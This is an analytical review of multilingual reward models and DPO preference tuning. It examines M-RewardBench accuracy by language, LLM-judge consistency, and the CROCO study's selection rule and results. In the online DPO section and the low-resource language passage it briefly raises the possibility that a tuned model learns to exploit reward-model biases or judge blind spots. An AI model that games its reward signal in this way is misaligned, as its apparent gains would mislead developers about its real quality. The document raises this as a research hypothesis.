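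A reward model could average 88.2% over 23 languages and still be right only 60% of the time in one of them, provided it averaged 89.5% in the others. Zhang and colleagues tuned their models in six languages besides English, but M-RewardBench has no pairs in one of these, Danish. Older reward models already did comparatively well on the other five, which are Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

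### Accuracy language by language

Zhou and colleagues published accuracy by language for their four reward models, but only for Chat and Safety. The table gives the English figure, the average over the other 22 languages, and the lowest figure, all in per cent.

| Reward model | Chat: English | Chat: others | Chat: lowest | Safety: English | Safety: others | Safety: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
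| BTRM-Qwen | 98 | 96.5 | 90 (Chinese) | 92 | 84.9 | 80 (Greek, Hindi, Persian) |
| Skywork-LLaMA | 99 | 89.7 | 74 (Hebrew) | 93 | 86.7 | 79 (Arabic) |
| URM-LLaMA | 97 | 85.2 | 56 (Hebrew) | 90 | 83.5 | 75 (Hebrew) |
| Skywork-Gemma | 88 | 80.7 | 70 (Japanese) | 93 | 84.5 | 77 (Ukrainian) |

The caption of their table describes accuracy as "uniformly high and consistent" and gives the variation within each evaluator as 5% or less. This description fits BTRM-Qwen on Chat, where accuracy is at least 90% in every language, but not the other three evaluators. URM-LLaMA's accuracy falls from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew. The abstract mentions accuracy above 90%, but only BTRM-Qwen's average over both categories reaches that level.

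Each figure is based on about 100 pairs, so small differences between languages mean little. The Hebrew result of 56% has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so it is compatible with guessing but not with the 97% measured in English. Because the pairs are translations of one another, we can also work out limits on how often the preference changed. URM-LLaMA made 3 errors in English and 44 in Hebrew, so it must have reversed its preference on at least 41 and at most 47 of the 100 pairs.

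An offset can't explain those reversals. URM-LLaMA scores rejected Hebrew chat answers much higher than their English originals, but it scores rejected Greek answers about as high and still ranks 85% of the Greek pairs correctly, 29 points more than in Hebrew. A developer has to test a reward model's ranking in each language to know whether it is usable there, because average scores don't show ranking accuracy.

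These accuracies may be slightly too high, because Zhou and colleagues count a tie as correct. A judge that gave every answer the same score would have perfect accuracy. Ties should be rare among reward models, whose scores can take almost any value, but common among prompted judges that give whole-number scores from 1 to 5.

The results for BTRM-Qwen also differ considerably between studies. Its accuracy on Chat fell by 10 points outside English in Gureja and colleagues' tests but by only 1.5 points in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The later study used about a third of the Chat pairs, which may explain part of the difference. Testing the reward model on the intended kind of prompt is more informative for a developer than relying on a score from someone else's run.

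### Pairs from outside the translated benchmark

Benchmarks made by translating English pairs can't test much that is specific to another language. MM-Eval, by Son and colleagues, covers 18 languages and does not use parallel pairs. IndoPref (2025) contains human-labelled Indonesian pairs. *mR3* reports accuracy on both, as well as on M-RewardBench and the English RewardBench, for judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The second column lists the languages of the data used to train each model as a judge.

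| Judge | Judge training | RewardBench | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 | 73.2 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | English | 91.0 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 72.7 |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 72 languages | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None | 90.3 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 72.2 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 13 languages | 89.6 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 68.4 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 6 languages | 79.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 48.2 |

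All six judges did worst on IndoPref, and none reached 75%. Indonesian itself is probably not the reason, because each of the ten best models in the 2024 tests was at least as accurate on translated Indonesian pairs as on the average language. People's preferences between two reasonable answers are hard to predict, and annotators often disagree, so the highest achievable accuracy on IndoPref may be well below 100%. Even so, a developer who expects 89% accuracy because of M-RewardBench could get much lower accuracy on real Indonesian preferences.

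M-RewardBench also separates judges poorly. Nemotron-Multilingual-49B and mR3-Qwen3-14B score within 0.2 points of each other on M-RewardBench but almost 10 points apart on MM-Eval. M-Prometheus-14B scores below chance on IndoPref. A smaller version of the same judge reached 60%, so poor Indonesian ability is unlikely to be the only cause.

The first three rows of the table bear on the claim that English preferences are enough, because all three judges start from Qwen3-14B. Training on English judgments raised accuracy by 1.3 points in English and lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6 points on the other three benchmarks. Multilingual training raised it by 0.7 to 1.8 points on all four. This fits the view that most of the ability to judge other languages comes from the underlying model. The advantage of multilingual training over English training is at most 2 points and may partly reflect the amount of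 data, because R3 was trained on about 4,000 examples and mR3 on 100,000.

These judges compare two answers side by side, while a scalar reward model like Skywork-Reward-V2 scores each answer separately. A direct comparison can reveal a difference that separate scores miss, so the judges' results on MM-Eval and IndoPref don't apply to scalar reward models.

### Consistency of prompted judges

Fu and Liu found low consistency in prompted judges when they asked about one correct answer at a time. Their result shows disagreement about the level of a verdict, not the order of two answers, although it is sometimes taken as evidence that rankings are unreliable too. GPT-4o, the most consistent judge, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts on summaries and 0.32 for grades on question answering, and was not always the most accurate.

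A judge's consistency across languages can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured both for one judge on six multilingual datasets. On difficult exam questions, the judge's kappa, which measures consistency, was 0.55, the highest of the six, but only 56% of its verdicts were correct. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, 74% of its verdicts were correct, but its kappa was only 0.24. A judge that makes the same mistake in every language is consistent, and its mistakes would all go into the preference labels.

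Some evidence suggests that comparing answers works better than scoring them individually. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, lists a study in which the average kappa between human and model verdicts was 0.49 for pairwise comparisons and 0.31 for direct assessment. Agreement in direct assessment was particularly low for Bengali and Odia. The pairwise figure is the relevant one for preference tuning, which needs comparisons, but it still indicates only moderate agreement.

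### Judges that look at images

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to vision-language judges, which compare two answers to a question about an image. They used Gemini-3-Pro to translate preference pairs from English into 24 other languages, including Kazakh, a low-resource language absent from M-RewardBench. They tested 22 models with the answers in both orders.

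On the general part of the benchmark, GPT-5 averaged 81.3%, and its results in all 25 languages were within 2 points of each other. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 68.8% but scored only 62.0% in Kazakh. InternVL-3.5-14B fell from 62.0% in English to 53.3% in Kazakh. Most models did worst in Kazakh, so results for the 23 languages of M-RewardBench may not extend to less common ones.

Low accuracy was not always due to language. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained to judge, averaged 49.5% across languages and scored only 50.1% in English. Several judges also favoured an answer because of its position. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on the general part differed by 36 points between the two answer orders. Scalar reward models avoid position bias because they score each answer separately.

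GPT-5 supplied the labels for a second part, about charts, so accuracy there means agreement with GPT-5. Three human evaluators checked 300 of these labels, and at least two of the three agreed with GPT-5 in 93.5% of cases. Qwen3-VL-32B matched GPT-5's labels on 70.9% of English pairs and 64.7% of Kazakh pairs, a drop similar to that on the general part.

Laskar and colleagues also measured how much the results depend on the translator. When they replaced Gemini-3-Pro with two weaker versions of Gemini, the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.8% to 64.4% and then to 58.1%. The effect was smaller in M-RewardBench, where Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points when they used Google Translate instead of NLLB, an open translation model.

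The four Qwen3-VL models kept the same order with every translator, and Laskar and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages are genuine. The stable order doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a poor Kazakh translation would lower every model's accuracy in Kazakh and could leave their order unchanged. Some of the models' apparent weakness in low-resource languages may therefore be due to poor translation. If so, a reward model could do better on answers that a language model writes directly in Kazakh.

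### Benchmark pairs and tuning pairs

Developers mostly want to rank answers from the model they are tuning, which can be much more alike than those in a benchmark. The Chat category of M-RewardBench takes its pairs from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which people use to compare language models. The chart questions in the vision-language benchmark pair an answer from Gemini-1-Pro with one from Claude-3-Haiku. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues drew all 64 answers to a prompt from one model.

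The size of the effect depends on how close the answers are. Suppose that two answers differ in quality by d and that the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The probability that it ranks them correctly is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a reward model ranks 88% of pairs with a certain quality gap correctly, it ranks only 72% correctly when the gap is half as large. With 75% accuracy at the original gap, the figure drops to 63%.

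For part of M-RewardBench, Gureja and colleagues used machine translations between English and either German or Chinese, with five versions of each text that people had rated for quality. Each easy pair contains the best and worst versions, and each hard pair contains two of the other three with similar ratings. Averaged over the four translation directions, URM-LLaMA ranked 91% of the easy pairs correctly and 68% of the hard ones. BTRM-Qwen fell from 90% to 68% and GPT-4o from 93% to 72%. Each model's accuracy fell by over 20 points when the translations were closer in quality, much more than the typical drop from English to another language.

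The English reward model that Razin and colleagues tested was 17.5 percentage points less accurate on tuning pairs than on other models' answers. A drop of that size would bring a reward model with 75% accuracy in Hindi close to guessing.

Other features of tuning can make ranking easier. Two answers by one model share its style, so the reward model may misjudge both in the same way. If halving the quality gap lowers accuracy from 88% to 72% when the two errors are uncorrelated, it lowers accuracy only to 80% when their correlation is 0.5. Pairing answers far apart in score, as Zhang and colleagues do, also makes the labels more accurate. The 88.2% figure could therefore be higher or lower than the share of their preference labels that are correct.

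A suitable test would have speakers of each language judge pairs of answers sampled from the model being tuned, with some pairs drawn at random and others chosen by the developer's selection rule. M-RewardBench isn't suitable because other models wrote its answers in English and Google then translated them.

### Accuracy and results after tuning

Gureja and colleagues say it is unclear whether a high score on M-RewardBench leads to better results after tuning. They cite Ivison and colleagues (2024), who found that reward models that scored higher on the English RewardBench did not necessarily produce better language models after PPO.

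In a small multilingual comparison, *mR3* tunes Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with DPO, using either mR3-Qwen3-14B or Nemotron-Multilingual-49B as the reward model. The two reward models are almost equally accurate on M-RewardBench, but mR3-Qwen3-14B is far more accurate on MM-Eval. If accuracy on MM-Eval predicted the outcome of tuning, mR3-Qwen3-14B should have given better results throughout, but the results were mixed.

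| Test after tuning | Before tuning | Tuned with Nemotron | Tuned with mR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, 23 languages (win rate) | 39.1% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| Open-ended requests, English only (win rate) | 49.1% | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages | 65.0% | 66.1% | 68.8% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), 55 languages | 60.8% | 63.4% | 65.9% |

The win rates are against GPT-4.1-mini, which also acted as the judge. Tuning with mR3 gave better results on knowledge and mathematics, but tuning with Nemotron gave a higher win rate on open-ended requests over all languages combined, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. In English the difference was too small to be meaningful. Both reward models improved the language model on all four tests, which suggests that a reward model with accuracy near 89% on M-RewardBench can be useful for tuning. Two reward models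 are too few to establish how much a further point of accuracy would improve tuning, and these two differ in size and training data as well as in accuracy.

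## The direct test: tuning on self-generated pairs scored by an English-trained reward model

To find out whether an English-trained reward model is good enough for tuning in Danish or Italian, a developer can tune a language model with it and measure the result. Zhang and colleagues did this in CROCO, released in May 2026, with two models that already follow instructions in many languages. *Contrastive Self-Distillation for Multilingual Preference Tuning* (Zhang, 2026), the slides for a seminar talk on the project, describes the models' earlier training. EuroLLM-9B's developers had trained it on 10.6 million multilingual instruction examples but not on preferences. Tiny Aya Global, a 3.4-billion-parameter model that the project calls aya-3B, had already gone through a light alignment stage.

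### From prompts to preference pairs

Zhang and colleagues sampled 20,000 examples from Dolci-Instruct-SFT, an English instruction set dominated by coding, reasoning, chat and mathematics. They translated them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish with TranslateGemma-27B. Each of the two language models then answered every prompt 64 times in each of the seven languages, producing 1.28 million answers per language. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the English-trained reward model, scored all the answers.

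For each prompt x, let μ_x and σ_x be the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The chosen answer is the one with the highest score, and the rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the mean:

$$y_c = \arg\max_y R(x,y), \qquad y_r = \arg\min_y \big|R(x,y) - (\mu_x - 2\sigma_x)\big|$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of answers fall below that point, or roughly 1.5 out of 64. The rejected answer is therefore usually among the worst few, but not always the worst.

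This rule picks the same pair after any positive linear change of the scores. Suppose the reward model returns R′ = aR + b, with a > 0. The mean becomes aμ_x + b and the standard deviation aσ_x, so an answer's distance from the target point is

$$\big|aR(x,y) + b - (a\mu_x + b - 2a\sigma_x)\big| = a\,\big|R(x,y) - (\mu_x - 2\sigma_x)\big|$$

An offset or a change of scale in the Danish scores changes every distance by the same factor, so the closest answer stays the closest and the highest score stays the highest. The Danish training data is therefore unchanged. The proof requires that the same offset and scale apply to all the answers competing for a prompt.

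Zhang and colleagues trained with DPO for one pass over the data. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They tuned a separate copy of the model for each language in the monolingual runs, and one copy on all seven languages together in the multilingual runs.

### Where the rule comes from

The selection rule comes from *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which studied English only. Developers commonly sampled about five answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of samples from 5 to as many as 200, the tuned models' results fluctuated or got worse.

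To find out why, they marked seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean (μ), and one and two standard deviations (σ) on either side of the mean. They tuned four language models on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 models, and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 English questions with an automatic judge. The best results came from a chosen answer at the maximum or at μ + 2σ and a rejected answer at μ − 2σ. With the pair μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than with the maximum and minimum. When the rejected answer was instead at μ + σ, close behind the chosen one, the win rate was only 34.6%.

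Labelled DPO doesn't use the distance between two external scores, but that distance matters when a developer chooses which answers to pair. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble telling close answers apart. Wrong labels may also be a problem for close pairs, since a reward model is more likely to misorder two answers of similar quality. Pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues suspect is a sign of overfitting.

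Xiao and colleagues also offer a method that needs less compute, in which the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of five random samples. They call this an effective stand-in for μ − 2σ, although the lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Zhang and colleagues used the original μ − 2σ rule. Xiao and colleagues tested the five-sample method with two reward models, one of them an earlier Skywork model. With both, more samples improved results until the gains levelled off.

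### Results on structured tests

EuroEval is a collection of tests that mostly require multiple-choice or short text answers. Zhang and colleagues used 32 of its datasets in the seven languages and averaged the scores over three runs. The table gives the change in percentage points after DPO.

| Language | EuroLLM-9B, monolingual | EuroLLM-9B, multilingual | aya-3B, monolingual | aya-3B, multilingual |
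|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| English | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| German | +1.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −1.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings. Zhang and colleagues state that aya-3B improved in 11, but their results show 7 improvements and 7 declines. The 14 changes are all between −0.5 and +0.6 and average less than 0.1, so tuning had little effect on aya-3B's scores on these tests. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.1, against 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B. At such a low temperature a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so the 64 answers to a prompt should be much alike and offer little contrast. Two of the seven Danish datasets also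 could not show any change. On each, aya-3B's score was identical before and after every kind of training, as if it gave the same answer to every question.

The largest changes for EuroLLM-9B each depend on a single dataset. Its 3.6-point gain in Italian comes almost entirely from a general knowledge test, where its score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. The other two Italian scores rose by less than a point. Its 1.3-point loss in Spanish comes from a regional knowledge test, where its score fell from 63.4 to 53.1, while the other three Spanish scores rose. Changes of about ten points in opposite directions look more like a change in how the model formats its answers than in what it knows, but Zhang and colleagues do not investigate them or give error bars for EuroEval. Several of the datasets have only 234 questions, so a change of one point is about two questions.

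Counting how many datasets improved reduces the influence of these jumps. In the monolingual runs, EuroLLM-9B improved on 22 of the 32 datasets and got worse on 10. If tuning had no effect and the datasets were independent, 22 or more improvements would occur by chance about one time in 40. This is fairly good evidence of a real but small improvement.

The multilingual version of EuroLLM-9B also improved slightly in three languages that were not in the tuning data, by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish. It improved on 7 of the 11 datasets in these languages and got worse on the other 4.

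### Comparison with supervised training

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, did much worse. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the translated Dolci answers in all seven languages, EuroLLM-9B lost 3.8 to 9.9 points in every language and aya-3B lost 3.8 to 11.3. Training in one language at a time was less harmful but still lowered most scores. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities during new training.

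A second baseline, Max-R, trains the model to imitate only the highest-scoring of its own 64 answers. It uses the same reward model as DPO but no rejected answers. In the monolingual runs, EuroLLM-9B declined in five of seven languages, and aya-3B lost at least 3 points in all seven. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO does better because it contrasts two answers. They reason that translation noise affects both answers in a pair, but becomes part of the target when a model imitates just one.

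The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because supervised training used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, 40 times DPO's 5 × 10⁻⁶. Zhang and colleagues chose these values after a search, and such a difference is common in practice. But a model that changes less also forgets less, whatever the objective. A supervised run that changed the model only as much as DPO did would show how much of the damage comes from imitation.

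CROCO's columns for two existing multilingual methods, ICR and MAPO, contain results for finished models of 8 and 13 billion parameters, not for EuroLLM-9B retrained with those methods. CROCO nevertheless describes both methods as degrading the EuroLLM-9B baseline. The ICR model, from *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), scores 40.7 in German, which CROCO lists as 6.7 points below EuroLLM-9B and 1.7 points below aya-3B. These gaps show that EuroLLM-9B was the better model in German to begin with, but not which tuning method works better.

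### Open-ended answers and two judges

Most people use language models for open-ended requests, which EuroEval barely covers. To test these, Zhang and colleagues used m-ArenaHard 2.1, which has 498 prompts per language on coding, mathematics and creative writing. Two language models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Magistral-Small-2509, compared the answers of each multilingual DPO model with those of its untuned version. The table gives the tuned model's win rate in per cent, corrected for answer length; 50 means no difference.

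| Language | EuroLLM-9B, Qwen judge | EuroLLM-9B, Magistral judge | aya-3B, Qwen judge | aya-3B, Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |

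The tuned model is ahead in 26 of the 28 comparisons. CROCO's abstract claims 28 wins out of 30 across 15 languages, but the results in the paper do not add up to that count. Standard errors for EuroLLM-9B reach 2.7 points under the Qwen judge, so a single result such as 53.8% in Danish is not conclusive. However, seven wins out of seven under each judge are hard to attribute to chance.

The judges disagree mainly about aya-3B. Its average lead over a 50% win rate is 11.0 points with the Qwen judge and 1.8 with Magistral, while the leads for EuroLLM-9B are 6.2 and 4.2. Magistral is less accurate, and random errors pull win rates towards 50%. If a judge is right with probability p, a true lead is multiplied by 2p − 1. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracies of 90.8% for the Qwen judge and 78.9% for Magistral on M-RewardBench, which would make the leads measured by Magistral about 71% as large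 as those measured by the Qwen judge. The Magistral figure would then be 4.4 points for EuroLLM-9B, close to the observed 4.2, but 7.8 points for aya-3B, far above the observed 1.8.

Random error therefore can't explain most of the disagreement about aya-3B. One possible explanation is that the reward model and the Qwen judge favour similar outputs because both build on models from the Qwen family. Tuning may have given aya-3B's outputs features that such models score highly and others don't. If so, it is odd that the same overlap hardly affected EuroLLM-9B.

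Zhang and colleagues also compared the models with somewhat larger ones from Google's Gemma 3 series. With Qwen as the judge, EuroLLM-9B had win rates of 10% to 17% against Gemma3-12B before tuning. Tuning raised these by up to 4.9 percentage points in five of the seven languages, so EuroLLM-9B remained far behind. With Magistral as the judge, the tuned models gained on Gemma only in English.

To test the method in languages with fewer resources, they tuned EuroLLM-9B separately in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. The tuned model beat the untuned one in all four, most clearly in Galician and Welsh, and did better than both kinds of supervised training. Its results against Gemma3-12B improved in Galician and Maltese. These languages come closest to the cases where the claim would be useful, because a reward model trained almost entirely on English preferences has had little chance to learn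 what a good Maltese answer looks like. But M-RewardBench covers none of the four, so it is unknown how well either the reward model or the judge ranks answers in them. If both miss the same faults, a model could win by learning those faults.

### English pairs and another model's answers

Tuning on English pairs could also improve a model's Danish, so an improvement after tuning on Danish pairs doesn't by itself show that the reward model ranks Danish answers well. If English pairs are enough, the reward model only has to judge English. Zhang and colleagues compared tuning EuroLLM-9B on translated pairs with tuning it on English-only pairs. On the EuroEval averages, translated pairs did better in German, French, Italian and Dutch, and English-only pairs did better in Danish and Spanish. These averages conflict with the paper's text, which lists Danish but not Dutch among the languages where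 translated pairs won, and with the results caption, which puts the number of such languages at five.

Four out of six is weak evidence, especially as the German difference is 0.1 points and the Italian one depends on the ten-point jump. The Danish result, which favours English-only pairs, is misleading because the advantage comes from one dataset, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, on which the model's score rose from 45.0 to 56.3. On the other six Danish datasets, the average gain is 1.0 points with Danish pairs and 0.2 with English ones.

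Results are steadier on the reading comprehension tests. Each has between 1,024 and 2,048 questions, and every translated language except Italian has one. The table gives the change in EuroLLM-9B's score on these tests after monolingual tuning. The last column is for tuning on pairs of answers that aya-3B wrote in the target language.

| Language | Own answers, target language | Own answers, English | Answers by aya-3B |
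|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.6 | +1.1 | −0.3 |
| Dutch | +2.1 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| French | +1.9 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| German | +2.4 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +1.9 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

Tuning on target-language pairs did better than tuning on English pairs in all five languages, with an average gain of 2.0 points against 1.1. More than half of the improvement therefore required no scoring of answers outside English. The remaining 0.9 points may come from useful rankings in the target language, although training on text in that language could have the same effect.

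The improvement also may not reflect better comprehension. These tests measure how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, so a model can score higher just by answering more briefly. Supervised training on translated answers raised EuroLLM-9B's scores on the same five tests by 3.1 points on average but lowered its scores on most knowledge tests. DPO had little effect on most knowledge-test scores.

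The last column bears on the prediction that on-policy data matter more than the quality of the generator. Over all of EuroEval, EuroLLM-9B improved in 8 of 14 settings when it learned from aya-3B's answers, barely fewer than the 10 of 14 with its own. On the reading tests, however, the gains disappeared entirely with aya-3B's answers. The same reward model ranked both sets of answers, so the difference comes from the answers or from how well the reward model could rank them.

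Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers, not their quality, is responsible for the effect. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the off-policy answers came from a smaller model, which they sampled at a much lower temperature. They say the effect appears whichever model supplies the answers, but they report only the case in which EuroLLM-9B is tuned on answers from aya-3B. Tuning aya-3B on answers from EuroLLM-9B would be more informative, because the off-policy answers would then come from the stronger model.

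Zhang and colleagues also tried online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and the reward model labels them immediately. They tested it only in Danish, with 16 answers per prompt. Online tuning stayed within 0.2 points of the untuned EuroLLM-9B, while the usual offline version gained about 0.6 points by step 200. They suspect that the model learned to exploit the reward model's biases. If all the competing answers were in Danish, an offset in the reward model's Danish scores can't have been the cause, but errors on particular kinds of answer could have been. The smaller number of samples is another possible reason, and they call the result suggestive.

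### How much miscalibration there was

CROCO is a weak test of whether tuning works despite cross-language miscalibration, because the reward model's score levels seem barely miscalibrated. The average scores of EuroLLM-9B's answers in the seven languages differ by at most about 0.9 points, while the scores within a language have a standard deviation of about 6.

If the scores are normally distributed, a random answer in the highest-scoring language would outscore a random answer in the lowest-scoring one only 54% of the time. A single cut-off at the median would accept about 6 percentage points more answers in the highest-scoring language than in the lowest-scoring one. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the gap in acceptance rates between the most and least accepted of 23 languages averaged 33 percentage points.

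Similar averages don't prove that the reward model is well calibrated, though. Zhou and colleagues compared translations of the same answers, but here EuroLLM-9B wrote new answers in each language. If its Danish answers are worse than its English ones and both get the same average score, the reward model is too generous to Danish. The published averages can't distinguish that from a case where the answers are equally good and deserve equal scores.

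The spread of 6 points has a different limitation, because it combines the scores for all 20,000 prompts. Some of it comes from some prompts being harder for the model than others, but only differences between answers to the same prompt matter for choosing pairs. If a model's 64 answers to a typical prompt differ by only a point or two, small errors in the reward model can reverse their order, even if scores vary widely across the whole dataset.

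Zhang and colleagues do not report the typical spread of scores within a prompt, but they give scores for one English prompt about making a video go viral on Facebook. The samples at μ − 2σ, μ − σ and μ + σ score −12.7, −7.4 and 6.5, and the best scores 13.0. These figures imply a standard deviation between 5 and 7, though a prompt picked to illustrate the method may well have an unusually wide spread. The lowest-scoring answer is incoherent and the highest gives structured advice, so almost any reward model would rank those two correctly.

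### Signs of mixed-language pairs

CROCO formally defines a separate set of pairs for each language and combines all seven sets to form the multilingual data. Both answers in every pair would therefore be in the same language. But several other details suggest that the multilingual runs pooled the answers to each prompt across languages, so that many pairs have, for example, an English chosen answer and a Danish rejected one. These mixed-language pairs matter because offsets do not cancel in them.

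The paper's clearest evidence that the chosen and rejected answers can be in different languages is a test that varied the prompt's language. Zhang and colleagues built three versions of the multilingual data, with the prompt in the language of the chosen answer, the language of the rejected answer, or a random one of the seven languages. If both answers were always in the same language, the first two versions would be identical. They gave very different results, and the researchers state in an appendix that the chosen answer in the second version is in a different language from the prompt.

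The slides also support this. One shows an English chosen answer next to a Danish rejected answer. Another counts the chosen answers by language, and the counts add up to 19,968. Seven complete sets would contain 140,000 pairs, whereas one pair for each of the 20,000 prompts would give only 32 more than the slides show. Training may have left out those 32 as an incomplete last batch, since 19,968 pairs fill exactly 312 batches of 64.

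In the chart on that slide, English appears to account for 7,284 of the chosen answers, or 36%, and Danish for 1,636, or 8%. The seven languages had equal numbers of answers, so each would be expected to account for about 14% if language made no difference. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the shares of chosen and rejected answers as broadly in line with each language's share of the data. The slides don't give counts for rejected answers. If the languages of the two answers in a pair were independent, and the rejected answers were either distributed like the chosen ones or divided evenly among the languages, about 80% to 86% of the pairs would be mixed.

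English's 36% share of the winners is hard to reconcile with nearly equal averages and a spread of 6. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread in every language, English would need an average lead of about 0.4 standard deviations to supply that share from a pool of 448 answers. With a within-prompt spread of 6, that is roughly 2.5 points, but the reported lead is 0.9. So either the typical spread within a prompt is closer to 2 than to 6, or the best English answers score further above the average than the best answers in other languages. The second could reflect better English answers, or a reward model that spreads out high scores more in English.

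Zhang and colleagues say their published code scores all responses to construct the pairs, but they do not specify whether it does so separately for each language. That the pairs mix languages is therefore an inference, though a strongly supported one.

If the inference is right, the prompt-language test changed which reply language DPO rewarded. In the main multilingual runs, the prompt was in the same language as the chosen answer, so a mixed pair taught the model to prefer answers in the prompt's language. This preference is harmless, but so easy to learn that it may have replaced some learning about quality. When the prompt matched the language of the rejected answer instead, DPO rewarded replying in the wrong language. EuroLLM-9B's EuroEval average then fell in six of seven languages, by as much as 4.7 points in French. Random prompt languages also lowered it in six, by up to 2.6 points.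 Italian rose in both cases, by 7.3 and 3.6 points, again because of very large jumps on individual datasets.

A mixed pair is also only partly on-policy. EuroLLM-9B wrote the Danish answer to a Danish prompt, but training uses it as the rejected answer to an English prompt, which the model would rarely have answered in Danish.

### The cleaner evidence

The monolingual runs avoid these complications because all the answers to a prompt are in one language, so they are the better test of whether ranking within a language is enough. For the seven main languages, they have only EuroEval results, since all the win rates in those languages come from the multilingual models. They have open-ended results only for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh.

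In these runs EuroLLM-9B declined slightly in English, where the reward model should be most reliable, and improved in five of the other six languages. If weaker ranking outside English limited the benefit of tuning, one would expect the opposite pattern. The result supports the claim only mildly, because the averages are noisy and EuroLLM-9B may have had less room to improve in English.

None of the runs tests whether a better reward model would have produced more improvement. Zhang and colleagues used one reward model throughout and acknowledge that another could change the results. They did not run a comparison with pairs labelled by native speakers or by a reward model trained on local preferences. A run with randomly assigned labels would also have shown how much of the small gain on EuroEval depends on the ranking.

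They also note that all fourteen languages in the study are European and use the Latin script, so the results may not extend to Hindi or Hebrew, where older reward models ranked translated answers much less accurately. Their largest language model has 9 billion parameters, and they used LoRA throughout, so the study doesn't show what would happen with larger models or full training. The hypothesis depends on consistent ranking within each language, but they did not measure this directly on the answers they used for tuning. They included no human evaluation, so the evidence for gains in open-ended writing comes only from two language models used as judges.

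## Other tuning experiments across languages

CROCO does not show whether a reward model trained on local preferences would have worked better than one trained mostly on English. Two studies from 2024 made that comparison. They bear on the claim that an English-trained reward model ranks answers in other languages well enough, but neither was designed to test the other half of the claim, that tuning works despite miscalibrated scores.

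### Reward models trained in another language

The larger experiment in *Reuse Your Rewards* covers summarisation in English, German, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each language, on 7,679 to 14,031 human-rated summaries in that language, and then used each reward model in all six languages. The summarisation model was mT5-XL, with 3.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned separately for each language. They tried best-of-n selection with 64 summaries per document and reinforcement learning with PPO, but not DPO.

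Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores within a prompt, so it is more similar to labelled DPO. With PaLM-2-L as judge, the English reward model picked better summaries than the local reward model in all five other languages. Its win rate against the model without selection was 3.7 to 7.1 percentage points higher than the local model's. A second judge, GPT-4, also favoured the English reward model in all five languages, though by only 0.4 points in Turkish. The English reward model was trained on 60% to 83% more summaries than the others, which may explain its lead.

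A fairer comparison averages over all the reward models. The average win rate, as judged by PaLM-2-L, was 58.8% when the reward model and the summaries were in different languages and 58.7% when they were in the same language. Training on ratings in the same language as the summaries therefore brought no measurable benefit in this task.

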